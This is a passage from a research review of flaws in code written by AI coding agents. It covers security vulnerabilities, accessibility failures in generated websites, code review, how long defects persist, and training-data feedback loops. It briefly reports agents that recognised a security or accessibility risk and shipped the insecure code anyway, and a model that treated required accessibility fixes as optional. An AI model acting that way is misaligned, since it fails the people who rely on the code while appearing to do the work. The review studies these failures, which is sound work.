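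Log injection is similar but has no such standard fix. Suppose the login page writes the visitor's name to a log file after each failed attempt. An attacker could enter a name that contains a line break and a fake entry, and anyone who later investigated the attack would read a forged record. In Veracode's first results, from July 2025, models failed 88% of these tasks, and they fail about 87% now.

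Veracode says the difference arises because models recognise dangerous patterns but can't reliably follow data through a program. This is reasonable for large applications but fits Veracode's own tasks less well, since each asks for a single function. It may also be that neither the model nor the analyser can determine whether other code has already cleaned the input. An analyser that treats such input as unsafe would then flag code that is safe in practice. It is hard to know how many of these failures are real vulnerabilities without trying attacks on the finished programs.

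Java is the other persistent weakness, with a pass rate of about 30%, compared with roughly 60% for the other languages. Veracode suspects that models have learned too much from old Java code, but has not tested this by changing the training data. It also points out that unsafe SQL queries far outnumber safe ones in public code. Models still avoid SQL injection more than 80% of the time, so frequency alone cannot explain which flaws they reproduce.

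When an agent builds a complete application, flaws can also arise from how it carries out the work. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) measures how often several kinds of these failures occur under different conditions. When the agent had reusable security checks, cases in which it protected one part of an application but not another fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but cases in which it put off a security task and then forgot it stayed at 28.6%.

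Asking for production-ready code reduced violations of unstated security rules from 24.2% to 6.1%, but failures in which the user had asked for something unsafe rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. The last two figures could represent as few as 1 and 3 runs out of 12, so the increase may be due to chance. Stronger models also reduced the flaws, by varying amounts.

In 90 of 434 runs in which a flaw arose, or about one in five, the agent noticed the danger but wrote the insecure code anyway. Kabanov saw the same thing in several cases, where a model described the right defence in its notes and then left it out. A Checkmarx executive concluded that the problem is execution, not knowledge. The one-in-five rate suggests that execution is only part of the explanation, and that agents often miss the danger altogether while writing.

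### Comparisons with human programmers

Most of these studies can't show that models write less secure code than people do. For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues selected only tasks on which the original programmer's code had failed the security tests. Human programmers would therefore score 0% on the benchmark, compared with 11.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet. This comparison is biased against people, just as comparing the agent with the corrected code would be biased against the agent.

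An older study by Asare and colleagues, which Kadam reviews, has the same limitation. The researchers gave Copilot only situations in which programmers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ code, so the programmers' failure rate was 100% by design. Copilot did not repeat the flaw every time, but it did so more often than it wrote the fix.

A user study by Perry and colleagues, also in Kadam's review, made a fairer comparison between people programming with and without an AI assistant. People who had the assistant produced significantly less secure programs, yet they tended to be more confident that their work was safe. But the study used an early assistant and measured how people worked with it, not how a current agent performs alone.

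Neither BaxBench nor Veracode reports a score for human programmers. To get one, researchers would have to give professionals the same tasks, without telling them that security was being tested, and run the same attacks or analyser on their code. There is good evidence that working code from models is often insecure on security-sensitive tasks, but until someone makes this comparison with current agents, there is no fair measure of whether it is more or less secure than the code people would have written.

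## Accessibility failures in generated websites

Generated websites are easier to compare with human-made ones on accessibility than on security, because anyone can run an automatic checker on a live website. But the human standard is low. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found a detectable WCAG failure on 95.9% of the million most popular home pages in February 2026. A coding agent can have a lower failure rate than that and still build a site that some visitors can't use.

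### How a page can work only with a mouse

From a page's HTML, a browser produces both the picture on the screen and a description of the page's structure, which gives the name and role of each button, link and heading. Screen readers work from the description, and the two can disagree. With the right styling, these two lines look identical:

```html
<div class="button" onclick="save()">Save recipe</div>
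<button type="button" onclick="save()">Save recipe</button>
```

A recipe page's save control can be a `div` or a `button`, and clicking either one saves the recipe. But a `div` is a container with no role of its own. The Tab key skips it, so someone who can't use a mouse never reaches it, and a screen reader reads out its text without announcing a button. A `button` works for keyboard and screen reader users with no extra code.

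Programmers can supply missing information with ARIA, a set of HTML attributes that describe elements to assistive technologies. Adding `role="button"` to a `div` makes a screen reader announce a button, but users still can't reach it with the Tab key or activate it with Enter. Badly used ARIA can therefore mislead people more than plain HTML would.

Other failures affect people who do look at the screen. WCAG measures the contrast between text and background as

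$$\frac{L_1+0.05}{L_2+0.05},$$

where $L_1$ is the brightness of the lighter colour and $L_2$ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. A fashionable light grey such as `#999999` has a brightness of about 0.32, so on a white background its ratio is only about 2.8.

The Americans with Disabilities Act also requires many site owners to make their sites accessible. So does the European Accessibility Act, which took effect on 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026).

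### What automatic checkers miss

Checkers are good at finding low contrast, unlabelled form fields, empty buttons and invalid ARIA. They can't determine whether a screen reader presents a page in a sensible order, and they miss many problems with keyboard navigation. HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built, cites a British government comparison in which each popular tool detected fewer than half of the accessibility errors.

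Checkers also accept meaningless labels, such as "image" as the description of an image. *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs* (Calò, Gurita and De Russis, 2026) looked for such cases in 300 pages that Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o wrote. The same three models acted as judges and found 541 problems, most often buttons with names like "Submit" and links with text like "Read more".

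In a test, the judges found 80% to 92% of 721 deliberately planted faults of this kind. But the total of 541 is only a rough guide, because the published counts for the separate types of problem add up to 1,086. Several judges flagging the same element may explain the difference. People also disagree about what counts as a problem. Four experts who rated 324 page elements agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance. They disagreed, for example, about whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with a single form.

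### Ninety websites built by agents

Most early studies checked a fragment of code or the first page of a site. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) checked 90 complete websites in use, all built by coding agents. The agents built 30 websites for each of three projects, which were a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with interactive charts. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, and the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The prompts listed the features each site needed but didn't ask for accessibility.

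For every site, the researchers used another agent to write a script that tries out the site's functions. On the meal planner, for instance, the script creates a recipe, adds it to the week's plan and ticks items off the shopping list. Each script saves the state of the page at several points, and three checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access Accessibility Checker and QualWeb) examine each saved state. This finds flaws in forms and charts that appear only after a visitor interacts with the site.

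Eighty of the 90 websites the agents generated passed every functional test, and the average functional score was 97.83 out of 100. But all 90 had accessibility violations. On average, 80.43 elements per site violated at least one WCAG criterion, with a range from 2 to 425.

| What failed | Catalogue | Planner | Journal | All 90 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text contrast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Name or role of a control | 16 | 30 | 12 | 58 |
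| Structure, such as labels linked to fields | 15 | 17 | 5 | 37 |
| Visible label missing from the accessible name | 17 | 10 | 9 | 36 |
| Language of the page | 29 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Keyboard operation | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Text alternative for an image or chart | 2 | 2 | 17 | 21 |
| Size and spacing of controls | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The flaw in the login page's arrow button belongs in the second row. Eight of the 30 meal planners had buttons with no name, and 27 had some form fields with no reliable label. Eighteen of the catalogues had a scrolling panel that visitors could not operate with the keyboard.

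The failure in the fourth row mainly affects people who control a computer by voice. One catalogue had a button that showed the words "EpochHistory, in context" but had the accessible name "Go to course catalog". The button may not respond when someone speaks the words shown on it.

The page-language failures look like an effect of the test itself. They occurred in 29 of 30 catalogue sites and in none of the other sites, and each time a single element was at fault. Something specific to the catalogue project, such as an embedded document, seems a more likely cause than a general tendency of the models.

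Low contrast accounts for most of the total, at about 63 elements per site. Huq and colleagues think that one poor colour choice often spread through a whole site, because agents define a colour once and reuse it for dates, secondary labels and buttons. The count is therefore higher than the number of separate mistakes, but a visitor with poor eyesight still struggles with every one of those elements.

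The researchers also combined the results into a score,

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{VP+CB}{2}\right),$$

where $VP$ is the share of interface elements with a violation and $CB$ is the share of the automatically testable criteria that the site violates at least once. The average was 88.33, which sounds better than it is. In the 81 runs whose reasoning the researchers could read, the average was 88.61, and about one element in seven had a violation.

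The choice of model affected the scores, but the choice of agent and the amount of reasoning had no detectable effect. In a comparison of 36 sites, nine per model, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77, with the two Chinese models in between. That gap of about 8 points is not much larger than the average difference of 6.6 points between the best and worst of three runs with identical settings.

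### What the agents thought about and what they checked

Agents spent almost half of their actions on verification, but none of the 90 runs included a check aimed at accessibility. In 39 of the 81 readable runs, agents mentioned accessibility in their reasoning, usually in connection with accessible names or page structure. Those runs scored 89.73 on average, about a point above the overall figure, and the number of mentions had no statistically significant link with the score. As with security, agents often recognised an issue without dealing with it.

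Gustafson (2026), a web developer, pointed to a similar complaint in Claude Code's public bug tracker (issue 56079) about a model that treated accessibility fixes as optional although the project required them. Gustafson blames the model, but the complaint is one user's account and can't establish how often the problem occurs or what causes it.

Developers may not add the accessibility features that a coding assistant leaves out. Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that developers without accessibility training didn't ask their assistant for accessible code, skipped manual steps such as replacing placeholder text, and couldn't verify the result.

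### Tests with blind users

Huq and colleagues also asked three blind testers to carry out tasks on one site from each project. The researchers chose these sites from the top quarter by accessibility score.

| Site | Elements the checkers flagged | Problems each tester reported |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 6 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Planner | 15 | 10, 7, 5 |
| Journal | 25 | 2, 2, 3 |

Every tester ran into problems on every site, which suggests that the detected violations are more than technicalities. But the number of flagged elements was a poor predictor of how much trouble the testers had. The journal had the most flagged elements but the fewest reported problems. One likely reason is that so many violations concern contrast, which doesn't affect someone who can't see the screen. Testers had the most trouble with the planner, probably because its tasks involve long forms.

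Three testers and three sites are too few for firm conclusions. All three testers were blind, so the sessions are weak evidence of how well the sites work for people with low vision or people who rely on voice control.

### Adding accessibility instructions

A Skill is a file of instructions that an agent may load when a task matches the file's description. Huq and colleagues found 3,658 different Skills on GitHub whose main purpose was web accessibility, and tested two of the 50 most popular. One is a general guide to auditing a site, and the other covers only contrast and includes three scripts that measure it. They edited both so that agents would use them without a request from the user, then rebuilt 24 of the sites with each Skill, keeping the project, agent, model and reasoning level the same.

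| | No Skill | General Skill | Contrast Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with poor contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Functional score | 97.44 | 78.43 | 94.27 |
| Runs with an accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

Both Skills helped, but neither produced a site without violations. The specialised Skill was not significantly better than the general one, even on contrast. The general Skill raised scores on the planner by 7.18 points and on the journal by 5.67. On the catalogue, four sites improved and four got worse.

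Some repairs caused new failures. Agents used ARIA to give buttons longer descriptions that left out the buttons' visible text. These descriptions may help screen-reader users but hinder people who rely on voice control.

The general Skill's accessibility gain came with a drop of 19.01 points in functional correctness. Huq and colleagues do not trace the cause, but the averages suggest that a few sites broke completely while most were fine. The journals' average fell from 100 to 87.5, which is what eight sites would average if one failed every test and the other seven passed them all. The planners' average fell to 62.5, which matches three such failures out of eight. Other combinations could produce the same averages.

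A broken site could also get a misleadingly high accessibility score, because the checkers may never reach its later pages. This can't account for the whole improvement, because the contrast Skill raised accessibility just as much while the functional score fell by only 3.17 points.

The general Skill modestly reduced the number of problems that blind testers reported. In nine comparisons between a site and its rebuilt version, testers reported fewer problems with the rebuilt version in five, the same number in three and more in one. The total fell from 38 to 32.

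Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* shows larger gains on smaller tasks. It covers eight models and 32 types of prompt. Without guidance, 12% of the samples passed the checks, and the best model, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 25%. Basic accessibility instructions raised the pass rate by 48.5 percentage points, and the largest gain with a Skill was 88.1 points. These results don't contradict those of Huq and colleagues, because a single page has fewer places for errors than a whole website.

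*Accessibility in the age of AI* (Gorla, 2026) warns that Skills can give teams a false sense of security. In 13 of the 24 runs with the general Skill, the agent never ran an accessibility check, even though the Skill is a guide to auditing.

### Whether better models build more accessible pages

In Kadam's tests of current models, security improved strongly with general ability. It isn't clear whether accessibility also improves with ability. Functional correctness and accessibility were unrelated across the 90 websites, but 80 of the sites had perfect functional scores, which left hardly any variation to reveal a relationship.

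*AIMAC*, a benchmark run by the GAAD Foundation and the software company ServiceNow, covers far more models, but its latest results date from January 2026 and the models are no longer current. It had 37 models write 28 kinds of page from prompts that did not mention accessibility, and checked the pages with axe-core. Each model gets a penalty score that weights a missing label more heavily than poor contrast and adds progressively less for repeats of the same fault.

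GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest penalty, 2.77, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest, 10.65. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worse than the older and much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The foundation suggests that models with better visual design skills may prioritize appearance over accessibility. It has not tested this, but the explanation would fit with contrast being the main failure, since pale text on a subtle background is a common design choice.

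The rankings don't carry over well from one test to another. OpenAI's models took the top three places in AIMAC, but its GPT-5.6 Sol came last of the four models that Huq and colleagues tested. So a good result for one version of a company's model is weak evidence about how the next version will perform.

### Comparisons with pages that people wrote

*Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025) compared code from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder with human code for ten real web projects. The models often wrote the more accessible version, especially on basics such as contrast and text descriptions of images, but they did worse with ARIA. When prompts asked for accessibility, the models added more ARIA and made more mistakes in it, as they did later in the Skills experiment.

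*Can generative AI create accessible web code?* (Abu Doush and Kassem, 2025) tested generated components, including a login form, with a keyboard and a screen reader instead of relying on checkers. All the models wrote valid code, but it often wasn't fully accessible until someone described the remaining problems to the model. The two studies are compatible, because generated code can be more accessible than human-written code and still be unusable for some people.

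Any accessibility advantage that coding assistants have over people is hard to measure. According to GAAD Foundation's *Government*, generated pages for government sites averaged 9.4 violations, compared with 37.2 errors on real government home pages. But the two figures come from different checkers, and real home pages carry code that a fresh test page doesn't have. WebAIM (2025) found an average of 65.5 errors on pages with Google's AdSense advertising, compared with 51 on all pages. The 80 violating elements per site that Huq and colleagues counted can't be compared with those 51 errors either, because their count covers a journey through a whole site and combines three checkers.

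The types of error suggest that models don't copy the web's flaws in proportion to how common they are. Many people, including Gorla, assume that models reproduce the flaws of the websites they learned from. Low contrast fits this assumption, since it is the most common failure on both human and generated pages. But 55.5% of human home pages in 2025 had an image with no text description, and that failure isn't among the six most common in AIMAC. Only two of the 30 course catalogues failed the criterion that covers such descriptions. The generated pages may contain fewer images, but Suh and colleagues also found that models did well on image descriptions.

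### Did AI make the web less accessible?

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, has scanned the home pages of a million popular websites every year since 2019. The average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in a year (WebAIM, 2026). Gorla thinks the rapid adoption of AI probably played a part. In its conclusion, as quoted by Agiledrop, WebAIM mentions "automated or AI-assisted coding practices" alongside greater use of third-party code.

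The claim looks weaker in a longer series. The last column here divides the errors by the number of elements on the page:

| Year | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50.8 | 955 | 53 |
| 2023 | 50.0 | 1,050 | 48 |
| 2024 | 56.8 | 1,173 | 48 |
| 2025 | 51.0 | 1,257 | 41 |
| 2026 | 56.1 | 1,437 | 39 |

The timing of the latest rise is, on its own, weak evidence that AI caused it. Errors rose by more, 13.6%, between WebAIM (2023) and WebAIM (2024), when coding agents were barely in use. They then fell by about 10% while coding assistants were spreading. The figure for 2026 is slightly below the one for 2024.

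The number of elements per page has also grown by 14.3% since 2025. Lancaster and Cutmore, like Agiledrop, give 22.5% as one year's growth, but that is the growth since 2024. Elements increased faster than errors, so errors per element fell. This doesn't mean that pages became easier to use. WebAIM warns that extra layout elements lower the rate without removing any barriers, and a visitor has to deal with all 56 errors, however large the page is. AI tools may be one reason pages are growing.

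Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, also considers the share of pages with at least one failure, which rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, returning to its 2024 level. Ott thinks a statistician would probably call this normal variation. In a sample of a million pages, chance alone would move the share by only a few hundredths of a point. But the list of popular sites and the code that many of them share can change from year to year, so a one-point change needn't have a single cause.

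The growth of ARIA does not appear to be the main cause of the increase in errors, though it has drawn particular suspicion because models tend to add a lot of it. Its use rose by 27% in the year to 2026, but it had also risen by 18.5% the year before, when errors fell. Between 2025 and 2026, errors per page rose from 57 to 59.1 on pages with ARIA and from 27 to 42 on pages without it. Pages without ARIA are only about a fifth of the sample, yet they account for roughly half of the total increase. If ARIA-heavy code from models were the main cause, most of the increase should have been on pages with ARIA.

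Some details fit the idea that AI contributed. The share of pages with low-contrast text rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, while the share with missing image descriptions fell from 55.5% to 53.1%. Models are bad at contrast and fairly good at image descriptions, so more generated code would push both figures in those directions. But contrast had improved the year before, and WebAIM's scans don't record which pages a model helped to write. AI may well have added to the errors in 2026, but these surveys can't separate its effect from other changes across a million websites.

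## How defects pass review and stay in repositories

A project's version history, unlike a scan of live websites, often shows which code a model helped to write. Git, the system most projects use, stores each change as a commit with an author, a date and a message, and many coding agents add their names to the commits they write. Researchers can therefore trace a flaw from the change that introduced it to the current version of the code.

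In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) list the traces that agents leave, such as configuration files and co-author lines in commit messages, and warn that these show only part of what agents do. Older autocomplete tools leave almost no traces, so commits that look human-written may also contain generated code.

### The developer who accepts the code

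The first person who could catch a flaw is the developer who asked for the code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly undergraduates, five short tasks, each involving a security risk. Of these participants, 33 had an assistant built on one of OpenAI's Codex models and 14 did not. Everyone could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
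|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to an SQL table | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure answers trusted it more than those who wrote secure ones.

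The security results are weaker than they appear in the paper's summary. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the overall difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.056), and no single task met the stricter standard for testing several at once. The figures for SQL injection also conflict. The text gives the share of vulnerable answers as 36% with the assistant and 7% without it, but the paper's breakdown of the answers puts the second figure at 21%, or 3 people out of 14. The difference between 36% and 21% could easily be chance.

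A larger experiment found no significant difference in security between code written with and without AI. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build user accounts and a list of links for a small website. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. The researchers checked each program for five kinds of flaw, including SQL injection and poorly stored passwords. More experienced programmers wrote safer code, whichever group they were in.

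The model, tasks and participants all differed, so this was not a strict replication, and the sample was too small to reliably detect an effect smaller than medium-sized. But the earlier evidence was also mixed. Jost and colleagues describe an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which students with an assistant made at most 10% more security errors, and another by Asare and colleagues in which people with Copilot did better on the harder of two problems. Together, these experiments don't establish that an assistant makes people's code less secure.

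### What reviewers see

On a shared project, the developer usually submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can discuss before someone merges it into the main version. Automated checks typically build the project, run its tests and check the formatting, and some projects also run a static analyser. A human reviewer mostly sees a description and the lines that changed.

The login page described at the start would probably pass review. Few people read warnings below a passing test result, so the warning about `utcnow` is easy to miss, and the button looks fine in a browser. A careful reviewer can spot the SQL query built by joining strings, but it may look like the project's usual style if the agent copied it from existing code.

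When developers produce changes faster, reviewers have less time to read each one carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of the period the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the rise happened across all developers at once, so its cause is unclear.

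The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A reviewer who approved a change without commenting may still have read the code. Reviewers didn't seem to approve AI-written changes more readily. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The volume of changes is a better explanation for the lighter review.

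*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' public repositories and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors whom the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

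*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members. When people do review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. He et al. found no such difference at their company.

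Automated reviewers can add work for maintainers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, and 14% more comments on each, after open-source projects adopted Copilot's reviewer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. The survey found no sign that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up, although its correlations can't show cause. Automated review may still catch many flaws, since agents often identified flaws in their own code when asked about bugs.

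### Why reverts miss silent defects

At the company that doubled its output, thinner review did not lead to more reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly and did not rise when a developer began using AI. In the two weeks after submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects.

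A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. A blind visitor who can't identify the login button on a page may leave without reporting the problem, and a deprecated call or an injectable query causes no visible trouble until an upgrade or an attack. Even then, the team would probably fix the faulty line and keep the rest of the page. Weaker review could even lower the revert rate, because people notice fewer flaws when fewer of them read the code.

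The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts increases, if pull requests increase faster. At the company, reverts per developer increased by 1.4 times, while pull requests increased by 1.8 times.

Data from other projects also suggest that agents do not cause large numbers of obvious bugs. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits. It also checked who had last changed the same file before each of more than 60 million bug fixes. Each of the three agents in this analysis had made that last change less often than chance would predict. These are only associations. Agents may get easier tasks, and the last change before a fix did not necessarily cause the bug. Like the company's revert rate, the census misses defects that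 nobody notices, because they lead to neither a revert nor a fix.

### How long flaws survive

Static analysers can find some silent defects before anyone notices them. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used three analysers to check 302,579 commits signed by Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Cognition's Devin. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and the study covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code. They ran the analysers on each changed file before and after the commit, and attributed an issue to the commit if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the issue was still in the project's latest version.

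Only 9.1% of the AI-written commits introduced issues, but those commits averaged about 17 each, for a total of 484,366. Code smells, patterns that make a program harder to maintain, made up 89.3% of the issues. Another 6.0% could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security issues, which came from 1.7% of the commits. In Microsoft's Data Formulator, for example, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user directly into an SQL query, as the login page does with a visitor's name. The code stayed for several weeks before the maintainer removed it.

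Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the latest version:

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

The oldest group does not have the fewest issues left, as it would if developers removed issues at a steady rate. This suggests that most issues disappear within weeks and that the rest tend to stay. The comparison can't confirm this, because the groups come from different projects and periods. An issue also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file. The researchers searched every branch of each project, so some of the missing issues may come from work that never reached the main version.

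Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm. The automatic check of whether an issue had survived was wrong about as often.

The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026. Nearly half of the commits were less than three months old, so the total would have risen steeply even if new commits introduced issues at the same rate as older ones. Liu and colleagues did not include a comparison with human code because commits without an AI signature may still contain AI code. Their results show that many flaws in AI-written commits persist, but not that they persist longer than flaws in human code, where code smells can also remain for a long time.

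Agents also remove old flaws. The AI-written commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. But they introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. The counting rule slightly favours the agents, because any issue that disappears counts as fixed, even if the commit only deleted the code around it. Some repairs were deliberate, though. In one project, Copilot wrote code that ran a system command in a way that could let an attacker inject other commands, and a developer later removed the risk in a commit that Copilot had helped to write.

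### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison group missing from the research on persistence. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other projects from the change in the adopting projects over the same months. This removes the effects of lasting differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them, as long as both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way.

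In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from the analyser SonarQube rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted.

These are totals for a whole project, so they rise as it grows. In a second analysis that accounted for project size, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects. Most of the additional warnings therefore seem to have appeared because the projects had more code. Maintainers still have to deal with them, but the increase isn't evidence that Cursor's code had more flaws per line.

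A configuration file shows that someone set up Cursor, but not how much they used it. The increases were larger in projects where the people who had edited that file also wrote most of the code, which supports the view that Cursor caused them. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures what Cursor added to existing practice. The models used during the study are also now old.

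### When agents keep extending their own code

Complexity can build up when an agent repeatedly adds features to code it wrote earlier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 projects divided into 196 steps. At each step, the agent gets the new requirements and its earlier code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. In one project, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files, and later steps add other programming languages, more complex search patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone has to redesign it or keep adding special cases.

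One of their measures, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function $f$ has a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)},$$

where $\text{CC}$ is roughly the number of branches plus one and $\text{SLOC}$ is the number of lines of source code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a $\text{CC}$ above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions with a mass of 20 each and a 100-line function with a $\text{CC}$ of 16, which has a mass of 160. Its erosion is 160/360, or 44%. If the agent adds the next feature by putting 44 more lines and eight more branches into the large function, its mass grows to 288 and erosion rises to 59%. The program may still pass every test.

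None of the 15 models tested completed a whole project. GPT 5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the steps. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a pattern of wasteful code, rose in 75.5%. Instructions to write good code lowered initial verbosity by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate as without them.

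Agent code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, which also deteriorated more slowly. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to agents, because Orlanski and colleagues based some of their rules for wasteful code on patterns agents tend to produce. The rates of deterioration are also hard to compare, because a benchmark step doesn't match any fixed amount of work in a human project. The increase in erosion and verbosity during the agents' own runs doesn't depend on either comparison.

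An experiment with an older model found a similar pattern in security. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) reports on ten pieces of C and Java code in which analysers and experts had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o was asked to improve each piece ten times in a row with each of four kinds of request, producing 400 versions. Versions from the first round averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, and those from the last three rounds averaged 6.2.

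| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Make it better, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

In one case, the model removed a bounds check in the first round when asked to make the code faster. It introduced some flaws even when asked to improve security, often by replacing standard encryption functions with its own.

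Shukla and colleagues started with code that had no known vulnerabilities, so their study could only show security getting worse or staying the same. It can't show whether repeated requests would improve code that starts out flawed. Nobody reviewed or corrected the code between rounds, which they describe as a worst case. More complex versions also tended to have more vulnerabilities, so some of the increase may reflect programs that did more.

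The model's weights did not change in either experiment. A flaw carried over because the model read it in the existing code, so correcting that code would have stopped it from spreading further. To spread through retraining, the flawed code would first have to enter a new training set and get past any filters, including models that developers use to screen the data. It could then influence what the new model writes in projects that never contained the flaw.

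## When model-written code in training data would amplify a defect

A flaw in one model's code can affect the next model only if the flaw stays in a repository, a crawler copies that repository into a training corpus, and developers train the next model on that corpus. Song and colleagues describe this process as recursive self-training at the scale of repositories. The flaw can disappear along the way, for instance if a maintainer rewrites the line before the crawler copies the repository.

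A defect persists if it keeps appearing in one corpus after another, but it is amplified only if it becomes more common than it would be if people wrote all the code. Suppose 30% of login pages written by people have the injectable query. If 30% of model-written pages also have it, the flaw persists at the same rate. If only 20% do, it still persists, but each new batch of model-written pages lowers the share of pages in the corpus that have it.

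### A simple model of the loop

The following formula is an illustration, not a forecast:

$$d_{\text{next}} = (1-a)h + a\,g\,d$$

Here $d$ is the share of programs in the current corpus that have the defect, $h$ is the share of human-written programs that have it, and $a$ is the share of the next corpus that is model-written. The ratio $g$ is the model's defect rate divided by the rate in the corpus it learned from, so a model with $g=1$ writes the defect as often as its corpus contains it.

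Take $h=30\%$, $a=50\%$ and $g=1.2$, and start with a corpus that people wrote. The first model writes the defect in 36% of its programs. The next corpus is half human and half model-written, so 33% of it has the defect. The following two corpora reach 34.8% and 35.9%. The increases shrink because the human half stays at 30%, and the rate settles where $d_{\text{next}}=d$:

$$d^* = \frac{(1-a)h}{1-ag}$$

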